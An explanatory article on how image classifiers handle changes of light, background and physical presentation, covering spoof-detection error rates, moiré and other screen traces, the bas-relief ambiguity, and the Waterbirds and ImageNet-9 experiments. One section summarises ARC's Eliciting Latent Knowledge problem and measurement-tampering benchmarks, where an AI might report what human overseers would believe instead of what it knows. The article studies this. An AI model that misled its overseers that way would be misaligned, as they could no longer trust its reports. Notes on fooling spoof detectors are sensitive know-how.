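# Telling real objects from pictures and look-alikes: how image classifiers cope with changes of light, background and physical presentation

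## How image classifiers work and what can change around an object

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one of several categories, such as "cat", "dog" or "car", after learning from examples that people have labelled. Suppose a classifier receives five images connected with one cat. Three show the cat in different places: in daylight, in a dark room, and on an ice rink, where people rarely photograph cats. The other two show no real animal. One shows a photograph of the cat on a phone screen, and the other shows a plush toy that resembles it.

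The dark room and ice rink images both show a real cat, so there is little dispute that the right answer is "cat". A classifier that gets these right can recognise an object under new conditions. The screen and toy images test a different ability, which is telling a real object from a look-alike, meaning anything that resembles the object without being one. A program that labels all five images "cat" has the first ability but shows no sign of the second. If a program instead answers "cat" only in daylight, it will reject the toy and the screen, but also the real cat in the dark, so its rejections are little evidence that it can tell real cats from look-alikes.

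### From labelled images to answers

To the program, a colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifier is a long formula that turns this grid into one score per category. The formula contains adjustable numbers, the weights, often hundreds of millions of them, and training consists of finding good values for them. The program takes a small batch of labelled images and computes its scores. A loss function turns each prediction and its label into a single number, which is large when the prediction is bad. An optimisation procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. In the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the quantity that training lowers is an average over the *n* training images:

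$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the loss. Developers want a low loss over all the images the classifier will receive in use. They cannot collect those images, so they use the average loss over the training images as a substitute.

This formula does not specify what makes a cat a cat, so the classifier can use any cue that lowers the average. That includes shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in training but do not define the object, such as the grass behind a cow. Lowering the average also does not require the classifier to separate cats from toy cats if the training images contain no toys, or if people labelled the toys "cat" too.

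An image classifier converts the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and computes its scores from that. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on models that combine vision and language, describes how a widely used design, the vision transformer, produces an embedding. The model cuts the image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side. Each patch then holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a first embedding of the patch, before adding a code for the patch's position. Further layers update each patch's embedding using those of all the other patches, so a patch of fur next to an ear gets a different embedding from one on a rug. An extra embedding, processed alongside those of the patches, collects a summary of the whole image. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer converts this summary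 into scores for a fixed list of categories.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, did away with the fixed list of categories. Their model, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. They trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two embeddings and is highest when they point the same way. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. It raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered the similarity of the more than one billion false pairings within the batch.

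CLIP can then classify images without further training. The user writes one prompt per category, such as "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP computes an embedding for each prompt and for the image. It chooses the category whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. It also converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one.

The choice of prompts matters a good deal. Radford and colleagues point out that a category name alone can be ambiguous, since a "crane" may be a bird or a machine and a "boxer" a dog or an athlete. A list of prompts can also leave out the right answer. If the only choices are a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog, a plush cat will be classified as one or the other unless the user adds a prompt for toys. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya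 and Rosenfeld, 2025) pairs the prompt "A photo of a real {object}" with "An image of an object that looks like {object}". Both prompts name the same category, so the comparison tests only whether the object is real.

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and simple example. LLaVA takes patch embeddings from a CLIP encoder and multiplies them by a learned matrix to make them the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The resulting visual tokens enter the language model alongside the question. The model then generates its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the visual tokens and all the text so far. As Vo explains, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If "a" has a probability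 of 0.8 as the first piece, and "toy" has a probability of 0.5 after "a", then "a toy" has a probability of 0.4. The answer to "Is this a real cat?" therefore depends on the image, the wording of the question, and everything the model learned about which words tend to follow which.

Newer models refine this design. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network, the merger, that compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch features into one visual token. Training first adjusted only the merger, with the vision encoder and the language model fixed, and then adjusted all three together. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and reduces these to 256 visual tokens by averaging. Each token then represents an area of 56 × 56 pixels. Fur and plush differ partly in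 fine texture, and the language model can use that difference only if it survives the averaging.

*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) contrasts models that attach a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model with "native" models, which learn to handle images and text end to end within one system. The attached design relies on the encoder to capture what matters in the image. If the encoder gives a cat and a good photograph of a cat nearly the same embedding, the language model has little information to tell them apart, however well it reasons.

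### What can change between training and use

Developers usually assume that the images a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training images. Distribution shift is any departure from this, written $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ in the University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift*. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give the example of a classifier that learns to name animals from one set of wildlife cameras and is then used on cameras in other places. The proportions of different kinds of images can also shift. If a cat classifier is trained on thousands of daytime images and only a few night ones, a pet door that operates mostly at night will depend on what the classifier learned least about.

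For a single object, the changes fall into five groups, and they act on the image in different ways.

- **Light** changes the brightness and colour of every pixel. In a dark room the camera also amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise.
- **Background** leaves the cat's own pixels more or less alone and replaces those around it.
- **Viewpoint** decides which parts of the cat are visible, and how large. From above there may be no face at all.
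- **Camera** covers lens, resolution, colour processing and compression, so that two devices pointed at the same scene record different numbers.
- **Physical presentation** is what actually stands in front of the lens: an animal, a sheet of paper, a screen, a stuffed toy.

In practice, changes in light, background and physical presentation occur together. Moving a wildlife camera to a new forest changes the background, the light and perhaps the angle. When a camera photographs a picture on a screen, the resulting image has passed through two cameras and includes the screen's glow.

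### Whether a toy cat counts as a cat

If a photo shows a cat, the correct answer stays the same when the light, background, viewpoint or camera changes, as long as the cat is still visible. A change of physical presentation may alter the correct answer, depending on what the classifier is for.

Someone searching a photo collection for "cat" will probably be glad to find plush toys and framed portraits too. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015) uses a test collection that likewise counts a painted horse as a horse. The collection has 50 categories, each about half photographs and half artwork. A pet door, however, should open for the cat and stay shut when somebody holds up a toy. A phone that unlocks by face has an even stricter task, because it should stay locked when shown a photograph of its owner, even though the photograph shows the right person.

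In the theory of distribution shift, covariate shift means that the images change while the rule connecting image to label stays the same, and concept shift means that the rule itself changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. Calling this covariate shift assumes that a cartoon cat should count as a cat, which is reasonable for a photo search. If the same classifier controls a pet door, the correct label for a cartoon cat becomes "not a cat", so this is concept shift. More varied training images cannot fix that on their own, because the old labels are wrong for the new purpose.

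One solution is to record both an object's category and whether it is a depiction. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a collection of about nine million images in which cartoons, drawings and statues of an object get the object's usual label and a separate mark, "Depiction". The mark appears on 5.45% of the labelled boxes in the training images. A pet door can use it to reject pictures of pets, while a photo search can ignore it. According to Cohen and colleagues, people make a similar distinction. They readily name the category that a statue or sketch brings to mind while knowing that it is not a real instance.

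Training a classifier to ignore texture and colour, so that it can recognise cats in any light or style, may also make it miss the differences in texture and colour that distinguish a toy cat from a real one.

### Counting errors

Ordinary image recognition is usually measured by accuracy, the share of images that receive the correct label. Accuracy works less well for spoof detection, the task of deciding whether a camera sees a live person or a look-alike. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes two error rates from the international standards, which call this task presentation attack detection. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs that the system accepts as real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is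 the share of real people that it rejects as spoofs.

Suppose a test contains 200 real faces and 100 spoofs. The system rejects 10 of the real faces, so its BPCER is 10/200, or 5%. It accepts 20 of the spoofs, so its APCER is 20/100, or 20%. The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of these two rates, 12.5%. The half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, which is also 12.5% here.

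ACER and HTER can differ when a test includes several kinds of spoof, because some laboratories calculate ACER using only the kind the system accepts most often. If the 100 spoofs were 50 prints, of which the system accepted 2, and 50 masks, of which it accepted 18, the APCER for masks would be 36% and the ACER 20.5%, while the HTER over all the spoofs would stay at 12.5%.

Accuracy in the same test is 270 out of 300, or 90%, which is misleadingly high for a system that accepts one in five spoofs. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of real faces to spoofs. With 990 real faces and 10 spoofs, a program that accepts everybody is 99% accurate. Its APCER is 100% and its BPCER is zero, so its ACER is 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss.

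A spoof detector typically produces a score, and the system treats an image as a spoof if its score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more spoofs but turns away more real people, so APCER falls as BPCER rises. An APCER therefore means little without the BPCER at the same threshold. Ngan and colleagues report the APCER at the threshold where BPCER is 1%, which suits a border gate with long queues and few impostors. They also report the BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 1%, which suits access to a bank account.

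### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish whether a single image holds enough information to distinguish two scenes, but it gives no error rate for any actual product. Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the background, and keep the rest the same, so a changed answer has a known cause. Koh and colleagues value such tests for clean analysis but warn that robustness to artificial changes need not carry over to changes in real use. Benchmark photographs taken in new places or with other cameras are closer to real use, but several conditions change at once, which makes the cause of an error harder to find. Tests with toys, statues and drawings directly examine the ability to tell real objects from look-alikes, though their results depend heavily on which look-alikes were collected. Laboratory tests of spoof detection on stored images give every system the same material and are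 easy to repeat. However, they leave out the live camera and the user, so, as Ngan and colleagues note of their own test, they cannot assess systems that control the capture or ask the person to blink or turn. Independent tests of finished products include the camera and the settings that customers get, but they cover only the spoofs that the testers thought to build. Reports of failures in use prove that an error can happen outside the laboratory, but they seldom record how often the same system worked, so they cannot supply an error rate.

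## What a single image can and cannot show: the theory

A camera records the direction from which light arrives, but not how far the light has travelled. A picture of a cat can therefore send a camera almost the same light as the cat itself. If the two resulting images are identical, no classifier can tell from the image alone whether the camera was pointed at the cat or the picture.

### How a flat picture can match a solid object

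The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in the front and a sensor at the back. Light travels in straight lines, so each visible point of the scene lights up one spot on the sensor. Suppose a point is at height $Y$ above the hole and at distance $Z$ in front of it, and the sensor is at distance $f$ behind the hole. By similar triangles, the spot lies below the level of the hole by

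$$y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

The same formula gives the horizontal position. Real cameras use a lens instead of a hole to gather more light, and $f$ is then roughly the focal length.

Only the ratio of $Y$ to $Z$ matters. A cat 300 mm tall at a distance of 900 mm and a picture of it 100 mm tall at 300 mm both produce an image 1.33 mm tall behind a 4 mm lens. The match can extend to every detail. If a pane of glass stands between the camera and the cat, each line from the hole to a point on the cat crosses the pane at one spot. If a painter gives every spot the colour and brightness of the point behind it, the image will stay the same when the cat leaves.

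The match is exact for only one position of the camera. From the side, the painted pane looks squashed, while a real cat shows its flank. Moving the camera straight towards the picture reveals less, because it only enlarges the picture, much as zooming in does. The proportions may then be slightly wrong for the new distance, since a face photographed from close up has a relatively large nose. But *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes an ambiguity in which a change of focal length compensates for a change of distance. A program without information about the lens that took the original picture can therefore infer little from such proportions.

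### The error that no detector can avoid

How often a detector must fail depends on how much the images of real cats overlap with those of look-alikes. Let $P$ be the distribution of images that a camera takes of real cats, and $Q$ the distribution of images it takes of look-alikes. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, $D$. Any collection of possible images, such as all those with stripes across them, has one probability under $P$ and another under $Q$, and $D is the largest difference between the two that any collection can give. It is 0 if real cats and look-alikes produce every image equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same image.

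A detector amounts to such a collection: the set $A$ of images that it accepts as real. It wrongly rejects a share $1 - P(A)$ of the real cats and wrongly accepts a share $Q(A)$ of the look-alikes. If real cats and look-alikes are equally likely to turn up, its overall error rate is

$$\frac{(1 - P(A)) + Q(A)}{2} = \frac{1 - (P(A) - Q(A))}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1 - D}{2}$$

because $P(A) - Q(A)$ cannot be larger than $D$. Statisticians know this as Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) restates it with a proof and identifies the detector that reaches the limit, which accepts an image whenever it is at least as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so actual detectors do worse.

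Suppose that 60% of screen images have visible stripes, that images of real cats never do, and that the images are otherwise indistinguishable. Then $D$ is 0.6 and the lowest possible error rate is 20%. The best detector rejects every striped image and accepts all the others, including the other 40% of screen images. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), which concerns AI-generated images, uses a version of the bound that holds at any threshold, in which the share of fakes caught cannot exceed the share of real images wrongly rejected plus $D$. If an owner lets a pet door reject the cat 1% of the time, the door can catch at most 61% of screen images, so its APCER is at least 39%, even with a larger model or more training data.

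*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* nevertheless concludes that real and generated images can always be told apart, assuming they differ by at least some fixed amount. This conclusion is weak for a single image. Any $D$ above zero lets a detector beat guessing, but if $D$ is 0.02, the best detector is still wrong 49% of the time.

$D$ also depends on the camera and on whoever makes the look-alikes. In the example, $D$ falls to zero if someone finds a screen position that never produces stripes. A measured error rate puts a lower limit on $D$. If a system has an ACER of 12.5% in a test with one kind of spoof, then $D$ was at least 0.75 for the images in that test (sampling error aside), but it may be much lower for a spoof that the testers did not build.

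### The traces that pictures leave

In practice, pictures often do leave traces in a photograph. The best known trace of a screen is moiré, the ripples or coloured bands that appear when two fine, regular patterns with slightly different spacing overlap, in this case the pixels of the screen and those of the camera sensor. Many sensors record red light only at every second pixel, so a sensor with pixels 1 micrometre wide samples red every 2 micrometres. If the image of the screen's grid repeats every 2.1 micrometres, the two patterns line up every 42 micrometres, and the photograph has a coloured band about every 42 pixels.

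*Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026) found in experiments that the moiré from a screen stayed largely the same when the displayed content changed. A spoof detector can therefore look for this pattern whatever the screen shows. But woven fabric also causes moiré, which follows the weave and the folds, so a detector could mistake a real person in a finely woven shirt for a picture on a screen.

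Moiré is also easy to lose. According to *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), it can change dramatically in type, scale and strength when the camera moves relative to the screen. Changing the lens's focal length can also make it appear or disappear, according to *UniDemoiré* (2025). Defocusing the camera suppresses moiré but makes the image less sharp, and *Moiré Zero* (2025) reports that factories use this method when they inspect displays.

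If a phone screen with pixels 0.05 mm wide is 300 mm from a camera with a 4 mm lens, the projection formula gives each screen pixel a width of 4 × 0.05 / 300 mm, or 0.67 micrometres, on the sensor. The sensor's own pixels are 1 micrometre wide, so the camera cannot record the screen's pixels one by one. Moiré arises when a sensor is too coarse for a pattern, but here the lens prevents it by blurring the pixel grid before the light reaches the sensor. Because light is a wave, a lens with an aperture of f/1.8 cannot pass a repeating pattern of green light finer than about 1 micrometre. At a distance of 95 mm, the grid would repeat every 2.1 micrometres on the sensor, and the coloured bands of moiré could appear if the camera can focus that close.

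The ink dots in printed pictures can also cause moiré, and they too merge at a distance. Some screens flicker too quickly for people to notice, but a phone camera reads its sensor row by row, so the flicker can appear as dark bands across the image. The bands fade when the exposure lasts for a whole number of flicker cycles. *Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes photographs of screens that show both moiré and these bands.

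Ink and screens also reproduce a smaller range of colours and brightness than real scenes contain. *On Disentangling Spoof Trace for Generic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) describes a program that isolates the traces of face spoofs. The program isolated strong colour distortion in prints and screen images, and folds and edges in paper masks, but gave no convincing result for a few types of spoof, such as novelty glasses. Colour distortion is smallest when the original scene was dull enough to fit within the range of the ink or screen. Glossy paper and glass add glare, but matte paper or a better-placed lamp can prevent it. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) lists glare and moiré among the signs of a display. The edges of a picture are not visible if the picture fills the frame.

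*Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (2024) reports that the second camera also adds blur, even when it focuses correctly. But a cheap camera pointed at a real cat produces blur and dull colours too. A detector that relies on these signs may work well with the cameras it was trained on and then reject real cats when the owner installs a worse camera.

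### What a second view adds

When a lens moves sideways by a distance $B$, the image of a point at distance $Z$ shifts across the sensor by $fB/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length, so near points shift more than far ones. If a 4 mm lens moves 10 mm, the image of a cat's nose at 300 mm shifts by 133 micrometres and that of an ear at 330 mm by 121. The difference of about 12 micrometres, or 12 sensor pixels, is easy to measure in a sharp image. On a flat print facing the camera at 300 mm, the nose and the ear both shift by 133 micrometres.

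A tilted print still differs from a real head. Tilting brings one side nearer than the other, but the shift changes at a steady rate across the image, while on a real head it rises and falls with the nose, cheeks and ears. Curving the print brings it closer to the shape of a head, but the nose still lies flat against the cheeks.

The test gets weaker quickly with distance. At 3 metres, the same 30 mm of depth makes a difference of only 0.13 micrometres, about an eighth of a sensor pixel. This difference grows in proportion to the distance between the lenses. Two lenses can be fooled by showing each one its own image, as 3D displays do with a viewer's two eyes, but this takes special equipment and careful placement. A system can get a second view from a second lens or by moving a single one, and some phones have sensors that measure depth directly.

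### Reliefs, where shape and lighting trade places

A carved relief has some depth, but less than the object it depicts. How much of that depth a viewer can recover from an image depends on what they know about the lighting. The brightness of a matte surface is the product of its albedo, the share of light it reflects, and the light that falls on it. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) points out that multiplying one and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the image unchanged. A grey wall in bright light can therefore look the same as a white wall in dim light. The slope of a surface affects how much light it receives, so a change in shape can also be offset by a change in albedo or lighting.

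Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, worked out exactly which shapes can stand in for one another. They assumed a matte surface, distant lights and parallel lines of sight, which is roughly what a camera has when it views a small object from far away. If $z(x,y)$ is the depth of the surface at each point of the image, their generalized bas-relief transformation replaces it with

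$$\bar z(x,y) = \lambda\, z(x,y) + \mu x + \nu y, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

The number $\lambda$ flattens the surface if it is below 1 and stretches it if it is above 1, while $\mu$ and $\nu$ add a slant. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that for every lighting of the original surface there is a lighting of the transformed surface that gives an identical image, shadows included, as long as the albedo changes too. The brightness of a lit patch is the product $\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ combines the albedo of the patch with its orientation, and $\mathbf{s}$ gives the direction and strength of the light. The transformation multiplies $\mathbf{s}$ by a matrix $G$ and $\mathbf{b}$ by the inverse of its transpose, and these cancel:

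$$(G^{-\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{b}) \cdot (G\,\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{s}$$

A sculptor who halves the depth of a figure can keep its image the same by moving a lamp from 45 degrees to about 63 degrees from the line of sight and painting the steeper parts darker.

Even without the paint, the images can look very similar. Belhumeur and colleagues took a laser scan of a human head and rendered it at 0.5 to 1.5 times its true depth, with the same uniform albedo each time. The renderings looked the same from the front. At a tenth of the true depth, the shading can reveal the flatness. Small movements help little, because the normal head turned by 7 degrees looks nearly the same as the half-depth head turned by 14 degrees. A side view exposes the difference.

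This ambiguity remains however many photographs are taken from one viewpoint under unknown lights, so taking more pictures as the sun moves does not resolve it. Knowing the lights helps, which is an advantage for a system that supplies its own flash. If either the strengths of the lights or the albedo is known, the only remaining question is whether the surface bulges outwards or inwards, and shadows can settle that. Glossy surfaces are an exception to the theorem, because the position of a highlight depends on the true relief. Knowledge of the object can also help. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* cites earlier work that used the symmetry of faces to resolve the ambiguity for them.

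The problem remains hard for real photographs. *MonoRelief V2* (2025), which reconstructs reliefs from single images, shows examples with substantially different depths but nearly identical shading.

### A stuffed cat has depth too

A good stuffed cat has the same shape as a real one, so extra views, known lighting and depth sensors, which all measure shape, cannot distinguish the two. A detector in a phone, pet door or robot needs a cue other than shape.

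- Material can help if the image is close and sharp, because plush reflects light differently from fur, and glass eyes differ from wet ones. But a taxidermist's cat has real fur.
- Motion requires a video. A live cat breathes and blinks, though a sleeping cat on the far side of a room may hardly seem to move.
- Warmth requires a thermal camera, which a heating pad inside the toy might fool.
- Behaviour requires time and perhaps a stimulus, such as a sound that makes a cat turn its head.
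- Context, such as a price tag or a shop shelf, is often visible in a single image, but it is a shortcut. Real cats can sit on shelves, and children carry toy cats into gardens.

An ordinary photograph shows only material, context and perhaps posture. Adding a measurement can raise $D$ but never lower it, because a detector can ignore any measurement it does not need. How much the measurement helps depends on how hard the new signal is to imitate. Body heat is easy to imitate with a heating pad, but a toy that also breathes, walks and comes when its owner calls is much harder to build.

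### Ignoring presentation and detecting it

$D$ cannot increase as an image passes through a classifier. Each layer computes its output from the output of earlier layers, so it can discard information about the image but cannot recover what they have already discarded. A detector that works on the embedding cannot beat the best possible image detector, because computing the embedding and then applying the detector is itself a way of classifying the image. If $D$ is 0.9 for the images and 0.2 for their embeddings, the lowest possible error rate rises from 5% to 40%. If training has left the embedding with no information about whether a cat is real or depicted, $D$ is zero and later layers can do no better than chance, even when the original image was full of moiré.

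Several common ways of making classifiers robust can also make them worse at telling real objects from pictures. Developers train on randomly blurred, recoloured and compressed copies of images so that the answer does not depend on the camera or the light, but this also teaches the model to ignore the blur and colour distortion found in photographs of pictures. They may also add drawings and toys labelled "cat". Many classifiers shrink the image before the first layer. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 to 224 pixels across turns moiré bands 42 pixels apart into bands about 2.4 pixels apart, and it erases the fine dots of a printed picture.

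Complete indifference to presentation is probably rare, however. Training on categories rewards an embedding that separates cats from dogs, but does not require it to merge real cats with toy cats. CLIP's training texts sometimes mention that an image shows a drawing or a toy, which rewards keeping the difference. A single system can also ignore presentation in its score for "cat" and report it in a separate output, provided that the shared embedding keeps the information and the training images carry a label for it, like the "Depiction" mark in Open Images. The argument rules out only designs that remove the difference before trying to detect it.

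### The diamond and the screen

The error bound applies to whatever information the detector has, which so far has come only from cameras and other sensors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021, presents an AI safety thought experiment about a system that may know more than its sensors show. The system guards a diamond in a vault equipped with trap doors and robot arms. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people judge the plan by the predicted video. In one of these futures, a thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in its place, so the video looks perfect. Extra cameras make the theft harder, but a thief might fool all of them at once, or leave a fake diamond.

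If the screen is good enough, $D$ is close to zero for the video alone. But the AI system derived the video from a model of what would happen in the vault, and to predict it correctly, the system may have had to represent the thief and the screen. ARC asks how to train the system to report this information. The obvious method is to train it on questions that people can already answer, but a system that reports the information and one that predicts what a human viewer would believe give the same answers in training. They differ only when people are fooled. The problem does not arise in the same form for an ordinary image classifier, because it receives an image and has no record of the events that led to it.

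A 2022 follow-up, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally it looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A screen in front of the camera blocks that light, and a fake diamond looks the same only because the thief copied the original. On this account, even an atom-for-atom replica is a replacement, although no camera could show the difference. The diamond's history is therefore what makes it the real one, and the pixels may not contain that history.

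Such a check requires a precise notion of the "reason" for a prediction, and ARC wrote that it did not yet have an adequate one. Researchers have since built simple test cases. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), the vault is a short computer program, and a robber can remove the diamond and falsify measurements of the contents' shine and hardness. The full problem remains open. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for the behaviour of trained models.

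## Experiments that change only the background or the texture

A photograph can contain enough information to identify an object while the classifier bases its answer on something else. Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds and has two cues. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. The bird's feet indicate the right kind of bird in 90%. If the two cues go wrong independently and both kinds of bird are equally common, the best rule weights each cue by its log odds, the natural logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

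$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20$$

The background has the larger weight, so it determines the classifier's answer whenever the two cues disagree. The classifier is then right on 95% of the training images, the same as if it ignored the feet. On images with random backgrounds, its accuracy falls to 50%, although the feet alone would still give 90%. No other way of using these two cues makes fewer errors on the training images, so the training itself worked correctly.

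Real classifiers usually do better than this because they can use more of the bird's features. Suppose the beak is a second independent cue and is right 90% of the time. When the beak and feet agree, their combined weight is 4.39, which exceeds the background's 2.94. Accuracy is then 98% on the training images and 90% with random backgrounds, but only 81% on images whose background does not match the bird. An average over ordinary images hides that weakness, so experimenters change the background on purpose.

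### Swapped backgrounds: ImageNet-9

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the standard training set for image classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of it into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. Each category has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The researchers then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

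The most informative comparison is between two sets of images in which objects were pasted onto new backgrounds. One set takes the background from another photograph of the same category, such as a leaf from a different insect photograph, and the other takes it from a random category. Both sets involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (a classifier that slides small learned filters across the image), fell from 82.3% to 76.3%. The drop was 6 to 14 percentage points for five classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine categories.

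The same ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the unedited photographs, so pasting an object onto a *suitable* background had already lowered its score by 14 points. This was more than twice the further drop from switching to a random background. Anyone who compared only edited with unedited photographs would have attributed the whole loss to the background.

Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with the object removed. These classifiers were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of that accuracy may come from the size of the hole where the object had been, since a classifier trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on these images.

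The paper's most quoted figure, 87.5%, is a worst case. It is the share of objects for which a search found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's category instead of the object's. Individual backgrounds varied a lot in how often they fooled the classifier, and the most misleading insect background fooled it on 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Training on images with random backgrounds made the classifier 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on the original photographs. Classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet were better at using backgrounds, but they were also less easily misled by them.

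### Birds in the wrong place: Waterbirds

The two-cue example follows a real dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. That leaves 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

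Sagawa and colleagues report the accuracy for the worst of the four groups as well as the average. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% in the worst group. In the average, each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set, so a program that looked only at the background would average 95% even though it scored 0% in the worst group.

### Training for the worst group

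Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images, so 56 images out of 4,795 have little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of training images in it. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

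1. Sort the training images into the four combinations of bird and background, and give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, take images from it and compute their loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with this loss, then rescale all four weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the network to lower the loss, taking a larger step if the group has a larger weight, and return to step 2.

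On its own, this method reached only 76.9% accuracy in the worst group of the test set. A large network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves the method nothing to improve. A much stronger penalty on large network weights prevented the memorising and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term to each group's loss, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This term puts more emphasis on small groups during training, because results on them carry over less well to new images. With this and further tuning, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell to 93.5%.

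A simpler method, which shows the network images from all four groups equally often, reached 88.0%. Most of the gain on Waterbirds therefore comes from showing the rare groups more often, and the adaptive weights add a few points.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether an ordinarily trained network fails to learn what the birds look like, or learns it but gives it too little weight. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained without any mismatched birds, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. They also found that the network's scores for an image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the two-cue example.

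If the network already represents the bird well, the last layer is the natural part to change. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the network as usual, then discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed. They build a balanced sample from the validation set, a smaller set of images that developers hold back for tuning. The sample contains every image from the smallest group and an equal number drawn at random from each of the other groups. They fit a new last layer to the embeddings of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They do this ten times with different random draws and average the results.

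The balanced selection removes the shortcut because half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds now have water behind them. The background's log odds are therefore $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and the best rule gives the background no weight.

| Method | Worst group | Average | Images that need group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7% | 97.0% | Validation, for tuning |
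| Equal sampling of groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | 88.0% | 95.1% | Training and validation |
| Worst-group training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 91.4% | 93.5% | Training and validation |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% | 98.1% | None |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 92.9% | 94.2% | Validation |

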